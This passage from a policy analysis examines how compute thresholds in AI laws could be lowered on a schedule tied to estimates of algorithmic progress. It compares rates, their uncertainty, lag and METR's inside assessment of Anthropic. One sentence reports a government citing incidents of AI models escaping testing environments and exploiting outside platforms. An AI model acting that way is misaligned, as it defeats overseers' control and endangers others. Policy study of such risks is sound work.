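Outsiders cannot currently verify either curve. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, using base models that it does not release. It could not simply publish the test text, because developers might then train on it, deliberately or by accident, and their later scores would mean little.

A government institute or an independent evaluator could instead write or collect its own test text, keep it secret, and have companies run their base models on it under supervision. It would need text from several fields so that a company could not distort the result by neglecting one kind of material. It would also have to use the same text every year, and measure loss per byte so that a new tokenizer did not change the result. Finally, it would have to retest old base models, which companies would have to preserve.

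The evaluator would then need to check compute, which is harder to establish from the model itself. Chip records and cloud bills could confirm how much compute a company used overall, but the evaluator would still have to decide which experiments and failed runs to count towards a particular model.

METR's work with Anthropic suggests that this kind of access is possible. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), METR said it had examined confidential data and was confident that the company's recent acceleration in capability did not come from faster growth in training compute. Readers cannot use OpenAI's published curve to separate compute growth from other causes of progress in this way. But METR could publish almost none of the data behind its conclusion, and the key words of one Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation are redacted. Nathan Calvin,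 whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspects that the unredacted version contains loss figures for Anthropic's models, but he has no inside knowledge.

This secrecy may be acceptable for a company's voluntary commitment, but it is a bigger problem in a law, because smaller developers would have to obey a threshold whose basis they could not examine. Companies do have a legitimate reason for secrecy. Pachocki says publishing OpenAI's loss gave competitors a clearer view of its position, and publishing the compute as well would reveal how efficient its methods are.

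As a compromise, companies could give the evaluator their loss and compute figures in confidence, and the evaluator could publish only each company's halving time and its uncertainty. The evaluator could apply the same secret text to open models whose developers disclose their training compute, and publish those results in full. Other researchers could then check the method on the open models, though not the figures for the leading companies.

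## What each rate and its uncertainty would do to a legal schedule

Suppose a legislature starts with California's threshold of 10^26 operations and lowers it for three years using the indexing formula. The final threshold could be between about a third of the original and less than 1/250,000 of it, depending on which published rate the law adopts.

### Seven schedules from one starting point

| Rate in the law | Origin of the rate | After 1 year (FLOP) | After 3 years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the final threshold |
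|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 22 months | Language pretraining, slow end | 6.9 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| Halving every 16 months | Retrained image models | 5.9 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $15 million |
| Halving every 8 months | Language pretraining, central | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 | $3.1 million |
| 6-fold a year | Benchmark scores, main method | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
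| 16-fold a year | Scher's median | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 | $17,000 |
| 60-fold a year | Scher's weighted mean, rounded | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | $320 |
| Halving every 2 months | Language pretraining, fast end | 1.6 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^20 | $270 |

The costs are scaled down from Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP. If chips keep getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, each cost would fall by almost another two-thirds over the three years.

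A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers only large AI companies and the best-funded start-ups. In a note posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less compute than that and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The two slowest schedules would still cover mainly companies of this kind. The 16-month schedule would end at roughly the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.

With an eight-month halving time, the final threshold would be only slightly above Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for DeepSeek's R1, so the law would reach any start-up able to spend a few million dollars on one training run. The sixfold schedule would end a little above GPT-3's training compute, which a new company or a group of universities could afford. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP, compared with two in 2017.

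At 16-fold a year, the law would cover a single academic laboratory that ran 32 A100 chips at full speed for four weeks. That schedule's final threshold is close to the compute at which early versions of GPT-3 began to do arithmetic. The last two schedules would cover a student who rented one A100 for two or three weeks. Such a run seems very unlikely to reproduce a model that once took 10^26 FLOP, and the experiments on scale-dependent innovations suggest that it could not.

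The highest threshold is 44 times the lowest after one year and about 84,000 times the lowest after three. A law that fixed its rate for only a year at a time would therefore avoid most of the damage from choosing a bad rate.

### Uncertainty within an estimate and disagreement between estimates

These schedules differ both because researchers reach different central estimates and because each estimate has a wide range around it. Applying five of the published ranges to the same example shows how much each factor matters.

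| Estimate and range | Central result after 3 years (FLOP) | Slow end (FLOP) | Fast end (FLOP) | Slow end divided by fast end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language pretraining, 2 to 22 months (90%) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^20 | 84,000 |
| Image recognition regression, 3.55 to 25.4 months (95%) | 6.2 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 8.9 × 10^22 | 420 |
| Benchmark scores, 1- to 50-fold a year (across three model families) | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^26 | 8.0 × 10^20 | 125,000 |
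| Time horizons, 1.9- to 37-fold a year (95%) | 2.3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.0 × 10^21 | 7,400 |
| Scher's forecast, 2- to 200-fold a year (80%) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^19 | 1,000,000 |

The central results in the first four rows differ by a factor of at most 13. Including Scher's forecast raises the maximum to about 500, which is less than the spread within four of the five ranges. Uncertainty within an estimate generally affects the threshold more than the choice of estimate.

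The 2024 preprint on language pretraining gave a narrower interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for its preferred equation, which leaves out the uncertainty about which equation is correct. That interval puts the final threshold between 3.9 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a 45-fold spread. Switching from eight months to Scher's median changes the threshold 180-fold, so a drafter who quoted only the narrower interval could easily reach the opposite conclusion, that the choice of study matters more than the uncertainty within a study.

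Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because they measure different things, so a legislature can settle part of it by deciding what the law should track. Reducing the uncertainty within an estimate requires more data or better experiments, and until those exist the law has to work with a wide range.

The four language-model ranges overlap between about 2.0 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The eight-month, sixfold and 16-fold schedules end inside this band. The two slower schedules end slightly above it, and the two fastest end below it. This is only a loose check, since the ranges have different confidence levels and several of the studies rely on the same compute estimates from Epoch AI.

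Rounding affects the final threshold much more when the estimated rate of progress is fast. For language pretraining, using the unrounded 22.5 months instead of 22 raises the threshold by about 3%, but using 1.7 months instead of 2 lowers it to one-ninth.

A legislature that wants to combine estimates must also choose whether to average the halving times or the number of halvings, because the results can differ greatly. If it considers halving times of 2 and 22 months equally likely, their average is 12 months, which gives a final threshold of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. Over three years, the two rates produce 18 and 1.6 halvings, which average 9.8 and give a final threshold of 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, more than 100 times lower. Averaging the number of halvings makes more sense if a threshold ten times too high is about as bad as one ten times too low. A median of several estimates is less sensitive to this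 choice, because the middle estimates are the same on either scale.

### The central estimate or one end of the range

A drafter can write the central estimate into the law or choose a slower or faster one. The next table shows how far the threshold would be from the right level after three years if the law used one pretraining rate and another turned out to be true.

| Halving time in the law | True time is 22 months | True time is 8 months | True time is 2 months |
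|---|---|---|---|
| 22 months | Correct | 7 times too high | 84,000 times too high |
| 8 months | 7 times too low | Correct | 12,000 times too high |
| 2 months | 84,000 times too low | 12,000 times too low | Correct |

If the central estimate is right, basing the schedule on the slow end would be a moderate error, though far smaller than basing it on the fast end. The slow schedule would exempt models that reach the target capability with between 4.4 × 10^24 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The fast schedule would cover those models, but also a vast number of much weaker ones.

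How far a drafter should lean depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the harm from an error grows in proportion to the number of halvings by which the schedule is wrong. Let m be the harm per halving when the threshold is too high and the law misses capable models, and b the harm per halving when it is too low and burdens developers who pose little risk. Expected harm is then lowest if the drafter chooses a rate that has a probability of

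m / (m + b)

of being at least as fast as the true rate. If the two errors are equally bad, this is one half, and the drafter should choose the median. If missing capable models is three times as bad, it is three quarters, and the law should use a faster rate.

The ends of a 90% interval are much more extreme choices. If we treat the interval as a range of probabilities, the true rate has a 95% chance of being no faster than the fast end. Choosing the fast end makes sense only if m is 19 times b, and choosing the slow end makes sense only if b is 19 times m. A legislature that has thought about both kinds of error is unlikely to hold either view.

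One legislature might consider missed models three times as bad as regulatory burden, while another might consider the burden three times as bad. For the pooled pretraining estimate, a rough interpolation between the published median and the ends of its interval gives the first a halving time of about 4 months and the second about 12 months. After three years, their thresholds would be 2.0 × 10^23 and 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, a 64-fold difference, even though both legislatures used the same evidence and neither took an extreme position.

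The assumption about harm could be wrong. Once a law covers every serious developer, lowering its threshold further may bring in thousands of students without making anyone safer, so the burden could grow faster than the number of halvings. That would favour a slower rate. But a single missed model could do irreversible damage, which would favour a faster rate.

A legislature that wants a safety margin can get a more predictable one by lowering the starting threshold than by choosing a faster rate, because the margin from a faster rate keeps growing. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests a "safety buffer" of this kind to allow for improvements after pretraining. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 and halves every eight months falls to 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP after three years, which is still a tenth of what it would be with the higher start.

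A legislature could also use two thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes an American law proposed in 2024 that would have required developers of lower-compute models only to register them and run benchmarks, while developers of higher-compute models would have needed a safety plan and a permit. A legislature could lower the reporting threshold at a fairly fast rate and the threshold for expensive duties at a slower one. If the faster rate proved wrong, small developers would bear a lighter burden, and the reports would help regulators find out which rate was more accurate.

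### Missed models and burdened developers

When a threshold is too high, regulators may never hear about a model with dangerous abilities. This matters most if the developer publishes the model's weights, because nobody can recall them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for this reason.

Some people who want international limits on AI worry most about models the limits would miss. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal to make algorithmic advances public and monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. A commenter adds that secret projects would be easier and that a pause on development could not last as long. A threshold that is too high could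 defeat the purpose of such a treaty.

California's government is also moving towards wider coverage. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The governor's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If a duty applied to every company, an error in the threshold would not affect who had to comply.

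The opposite concern is the burden on small developers and academics. David Sacks wrote that a draft federal bill with a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He was objecting to a cutoff, not to an automatic decline. A threshold starting at 10^26 FLOP would fall below 10^25 after 15 months on the sixfold schedule, 27 months on the eight-month schedule, and more than four years on the 16-month schedule.

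Concern for start-ups also shaped California's current law. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening them. Legislators then raised the figure to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered, and replaced it with the annual recommendations to the Legislature. This makes it harder to lower the threshold quickly.

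Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope and warns that developers could face a patchwork of state definitions. Automatic schedules could add to it. If two states both started at 10^26 FLOP, but one used a halving time of eight months and the other sixteen, their thresholds would differ almost fivefold after three years. The article also describes a Michigan bill with no compute threshold, which would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on any one model. Under that test, most academics and small start-ups would be exempt no matter how efficient training became.

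*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that covering more models means more work for regulators as well as developers. It also argued, when it was published, that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks. An agency that has to read reports on hundreds of weak models has less time for the few that might be dangerous.

Which of these errors is worse depends partly on the rest of the law. The European Commission can designate an individual model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold, so it can correct some omissions. California's threshold definition includes no such power, but its revenue test spares small developers the heaviest duties. According to the National Law Review, every developer above the threshold must still publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. Other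 things being equal, the EU can better tolerate a schedule that is somewhat too slow, and California one that is somewhat too fast.

### More models above a fixed threshold every year

The law would cover more models over time even if legislators never lowered the threshold. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that better computing technology and continued investment could bring more models above California's threshold, and describes the annual review as a response to this "scope creep".

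Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how large the effect could be. They started with 296 notable AI models from 2017 to 2023 in an Epoch AI database. They then projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much of it developers would spend on training released models, and divided that amount among models of different sizes according to past patterns. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions to get a median and a 90% interval for each year.

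| Models above a fixed threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32 to 64) | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3 to 11) | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0 to 0) | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Suppose the three-year schedule ran from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. With a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the median number of covered models would rise from 7 to 81. If the threshold halved every 16 or 22 months, interpolating between the forecasts gives roughly 120 to 140 models. Growth in compute would therefore add more covered models than lowering the threshold at either of those rates. If the threshold halved every eight months, the total would exceed 165. Faster schedules would end far below any threshold in the forecast.

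These totals count models, not companies, and one company may release several. Some of the models would also fall outside a given law, such as those released only in China. But the database includes only models that meet a test of importance, such as heavy use or a high training cost, so it misses many small ones. Kumar and Manning warn that their medians are likely to be too low, especially for models far below the frontier. The forecast is therefore least useful for the fast schedules, where a drafter most needs to know how many developers the law would reach.

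The forecast also depends on how quickly compute grows. Kumar and Manning assumed that the total used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical trend of 6.3-fold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That figure is not directly comparable with the 3.4-fold forecast, which also assumes that a rising share of available chips goes to AI work. If that share stopped rising, total compute would probably grow more slowly than Kumar and Manning assumed, and fewer models would cross each threshold.

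As a check, they ran their method for 2020 to 2023, and its 90% intervals contained every observed count. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had used data from the same years to set up the method, which weakens that evidence. The method also gave 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. This is better evidence, although they had fixed the size of that year's largest model in advance.

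Kumar and Manning say this growth could strain regulators and burden a growing number of developers. They suggest lightening duties for less risky models while expanding regulators' capacity, or excluding some models altogether. They also tested thresholds tied to the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. This would keep the workload steady, but as the largest runs grew, the rule would stop covering new models of a given capability.

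A law can cover a growing number of models and still miss some of the most capable ones. Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some frontier ones, took fewer than 10^26 operations. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less", and cites Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who clarified that the figures include post-training. Counting reinforcement learning would therefore not bring these models above California's threshold.

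The disclosure is consistent with the forecast, since other companies may have trained many models above 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the wording also allows for Anthropic's largest models, such as Claude Fable, to have used more. But the disclosure shows that outside estimates of compute can be unreliable. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations for its Claude Opus 4 models, and now considers a quarter of that. If outsiders have overestimated compute at other companies too, fewer models than expected will exceed any given threshold.

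It also strengthens the case for some reduction, even though the fixed threshold is already covering more models. How soon a reduction would help depends on the rate. A company that kept training frontier models with 5 × 10^25 operations would come under the law once the threshold had halved. Halving would take 22 months at the slow end of the pretraining interval and 8 months at its central estimate, but less than 5 months at sixfold a year. Cutting the starting threshold to below 5 × 10^25 would cover the company's next model immediately, without fixing a faster rate in the law for the following three years.

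## How old the measurements are when a schedule takes effect

The eight-month estimate is already about three years behind current models, and the time it takes to pass a law adds to this lag.

### The eight-month figure since 2023

The newest models in Ho and colleagues' data date from 2023. The preprint appeared in March 2024, and the December 2024 revision corrected the data but added no newer models. The data therefore end before capability scores began to rise faster in 2024.

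Other writers kept using the estimate in slightly different forms. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) put it at about 2.5-fold a year, and Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) put it at about 3-fold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) took eight months as the historical rate and found no clear evidence that it would change, provided compute and data kept growing.

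The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), used a range of 2- to 6-fold a year for both past progress and a projection to 2030. The newest models behind that range will be seven years old by 2030. The report cites the revised version of the study, but its range matches the preprint's. It also warns that experts disagree about how long such gains can last. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, instead cites the newer benchmark-based estimate of about sixfold a year.

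Lawmaking adds further delay. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, including the 10^25 FLOP threshold, in December 2023, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply 20 months later, in August 2025. If a legislature had adopted the eight-month figure when the preprint came out and taken the same 20 months to apply it, its schedule would have started in November 2025. By the end of a three-year schedule, the newest models in the study would be almost five years old.

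### A starting level from 2023

Lag can make a schedule's starting level wrong even if its rate is right. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is the same one that President Biden's executive order used in October 2023. The state's first annual review is due by 1 January 2027, so the earliest it could lead to a reduction is about early 2027.

Three years at an eight-month halving time is 4.5 halvings, or a factor of about 23. The threshold in early 2027 should therefore be about 4.4 × 10^24 operations to cover the capability that required 10^26 in late 2023. If the schedule starts from 10^26 in 2027 and halves every eight months, the threshold will be about 23 times too high in every later year.

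The remedy is to count from the date of the original number. If L is the number of months between that date and the start of the schedule, the formula becomes

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−(t + L)/h)

This correction depends on the rate of progress. Over the same three years, it would be a factor of 4.8 with a halving time of 16 months and a factor of 216 with sixfold progress a year. It also depends on which models legislators had in mind. If California's legislators were thinking of the models of September 2025 when they enacted the threshold, L is only about 15 months, and the correction with a halving time of eight months is a factor of 3.7. A law with a schedule should therefore state which year's methods its starting level assumes.

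A regulator could avoid using the rate by choosing a reference model from the right year and finding the least compute now needed to match it. This would be fairly easy for the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, because GPT-4 and a few other models from 2023 used roughly that much. It would be harder for 10^26 FLOP, because probably no model from 2023 used that much. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the largest training runs had "now likely exceeded" that level.

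### A rate that has changed

If a schedule uses an outdated rate, its error grows over time. Suppose the threshold starts at the right level and halves every eight months, but the compute needed for the target capability falls sixfold a year. After one year the threshold is 2.1 times too high. After three years it is almost ten times too high, because the compute needed has fallen 216-fold and the threshold only 23-fold.

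Progress could also slow down. If the true halving time lengthened to 16 months, an eight-month schedule would leave the threshold 4.8 times too low after three years.

The next table combines these cases for a schedule that begins in early 2027 and halves the threshold every eight months. It assumes that eight months was the right halving time until then.

| Starting level | True rate from 2027 | Error at the start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
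|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not corrected | Halving every 8 months | 23 times too high | 23 times too high | 23 times too high |
| Corrected | 6-fold a year | None | 2.1 times too high | 9.5 times too high |
| Corrected | Halving every 16 months | None | 1.7 times too low | 4.8 times too low |
| Not corrected | 6-fold a year | 23 times too high | 48 times too high | 216 times too high |
| Not corrected | Halving every 16 months | 23 times too high | 13 times too high | 4.8 times too high |

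In the last row, the two errors partly cancel by chance. If progress has instead been sixfold a year since late 2023, an uncorrected threshold would start 216 times too high and be about 2,000 times too high after three years. Correcting the starting level at the eight-month rate would still leave it almost ten times too high on the first day, because that rate would itself be outdated.

### Why the lag is hard to shorten

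Outsiders can find out when a new model was released and test it, but they rarely know how much compute it took. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the jump in capability scores that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but its analyst could not find reliable compute estimates for recent models. Leaked information suggested that Mythos belonged to a new, larger class of model, so part of the jump may have come from extra compute, which would not justify lowering the threshold.

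Companies also keep their methods secret. Outside researchers can only retrain models with the methods they know about, so experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' trail the leading companies by however long a method stays private.

Measuring progress by release dates adds another delay, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. If this delay is constant, the latest public model is out of date but the measured rate of progress is still correct, whereas a changing delay makes the rate wrong too. Suppose a company finishes two models 12 months apart and releases the first after two months and the second after six. The releases are then 16 months apart, so a sixfold annual gain looks like a 3.8-fold one.

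Tests can also fall behind the models they measure. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. A lower bound like this cannot show how much faster progress has become.

Few models set a new record each year, so even good tests would be slow to reveal a change in the pace of progress. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and the uncertainty interval for a single score can span seven points. If the pace doubled, the best model would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months and 7 points above after six. A regulator would probably need at least half a year and several new models to be confident that the pace had changed.

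Identifying the kind of change takes longer still. Epoch AI compares a straight line with a line that bends once and with several curves that keep getting steeper. The bent line and the curves can look almost identical at first, but they call for different schedules, because the halving time shortens only once with a bend and keeps shrinking with a steepening curve.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

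METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much sooner people with inside access can detect a change. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings a week later, on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

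METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The baseline matters, and news reports can leave it out. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compared the pace with "a year ago", which is roughly when the faster period began.

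Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that METR could date each model by when most Anthropic employees gained access to it, and could include models that the company never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Adding the unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider with only the public scores could reasonably have left the schedule unchanged.

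Anthropic's public and private reports also differed in what they disclosed. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public learned of that judgement almost four months later. A speed-up in research is a reason to re-measure the rate of algorithmic progress early, although it is not itself a measure of that rate.

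The public cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The published part would make a poor basis for a new halving time. Its main estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, comes from Anthropic's version of the capability index. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic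 before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

Converting the speed-up into a rate makes these differences far larger. In the benchmark study by Ho, Denain and colleagues, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about 0.30 from better methods and 0.25 from more compute. Suppose the total doubled to 1.10 and the contribution of compute stayed the same, in line with METR's finding that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Better methods would then contribute 0.85 units a year. With the study's average k of 0.168, the annual factor would be

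e^(0.85/0.168) ≈ 158

instead of 6. If capability grew only 1.4 times as fast, the factor would be about 22. METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 would give anything from about 8 to 3,000. This is a rough exercise that applies an industry-wide trend and a k from Meta's models to one company. But it shows why "twice as fast" cannot simply mean halving h.

### Age of the estimates and ease of updating them

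| Estimate | Newest models or methods | Age in January 2027 | What an update requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2019 | About 7 years | Retraining old and new designs |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 2023 | About 3 years | Recent models with published size, training data and perplexity |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2025 | 1 to 2 years | A new set of small training runs |
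| Scher, least compute for each score | September 2025 | 15 months | New scores and compute estimates |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, benchmarks | Autumn 2025 | Just over a year | New scores, and new model families with known compute |
| METR, Anthropic's capability scores | October 2026 | About 3 months | Weeks of access to a company |
| OpenAI's loss curve | November 2026 | About 2 months | New loss figures from OpenAI, and compute figures to obtain a rate |

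The pretraining regression is one of the hardest estimates to update because leading companies no longer publish the figures it needs. It also averages progress over eleven years, so its data is older than its newest models suggest. If the models were spread evenly over that period, their average age in January 2027 would be more than eight years.

The benchmark estimate looks much easier to refresh, but new scores do not update k, one of the values that determine the annual factor. Ho, Denain and colleagues report that fitting their capability scale usually takes a few seconds, and Epoch AI keeps adding new results to its version. The newest Meta models used to estimate k, however, date from July 2024. If a regulator kept the old k while training methods changed, the estimate would look current but still rest partly on models from 2023 and 2024.

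Small experiments like Patel and Han's are the easiest for a public body to repeat every year, because they need no company's permission. However, they use far less compute than the legal thresholds and cannot include methods that companies keep secret. The two most recent sources describe leading companies, but neither gives a halving time, and outsiders cannot reproduce their results.

Companies could shorten the lag by disclosing more. Kaplan notes that they rarely share pretraining loss data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three regular measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. None of the three measurements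 is an efficiency rate, but the evaluators could collect each new model's compute and test scores on the date it enters internal use, which are the data needed to calculate one.

### Fresh data and short-lived jumps

A newer estimate is more likely to describe current progress, but it usually covers less time, so one unusual model can dominate it. The Mythos jump may be temporary if it came from a larger training run. The 2026 break in OpenAI's loss may likewise reflect a backlog of delayed work.

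It can also be a mistake for a regulator to wait for a jump in the rate of progress to fade. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete was growing about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's assessment suggests that this slowdown had not happened by October 2026, at least for Anthropic. A regulator who had dismissed the faster growth as temporary would have kept the threshold too high.

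Averaging over a longer period reduces the effect of a jump but makes the estimate older. A rate averaged over the past three years describes progress about 18 months ago, and any delay in publication or lawmaking adds to that age.

A regulator using a recent measurement can also easily mistake a one-time drop for a yearly rate. Suppose a new method cuts the compute needed for a capability 11.3-fold in one year, while the threshold falls by the usual 2.8-fold and ends up four times too high. Progress then returns to 2.8-fold a year. If the regulator lowers the threshold 11.3-fold in the following year only, it returns to the right level. If the regulator does this for three years, the threshold ends up 16 times too low.

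Measuring the total fall in required compute since a fixed date, and repeating the measurement every year, would limit the error from both jumps and slowdowns in progress. The threshold would always be about a year behind, which would make it 2.8 times too high if required compute halves every eight months. The regulator could correct for this by starting the threshold that much lower. A mistake in one year's measurement would last only until the next, because each measurement would cover the whole period instead of building on the previous result.
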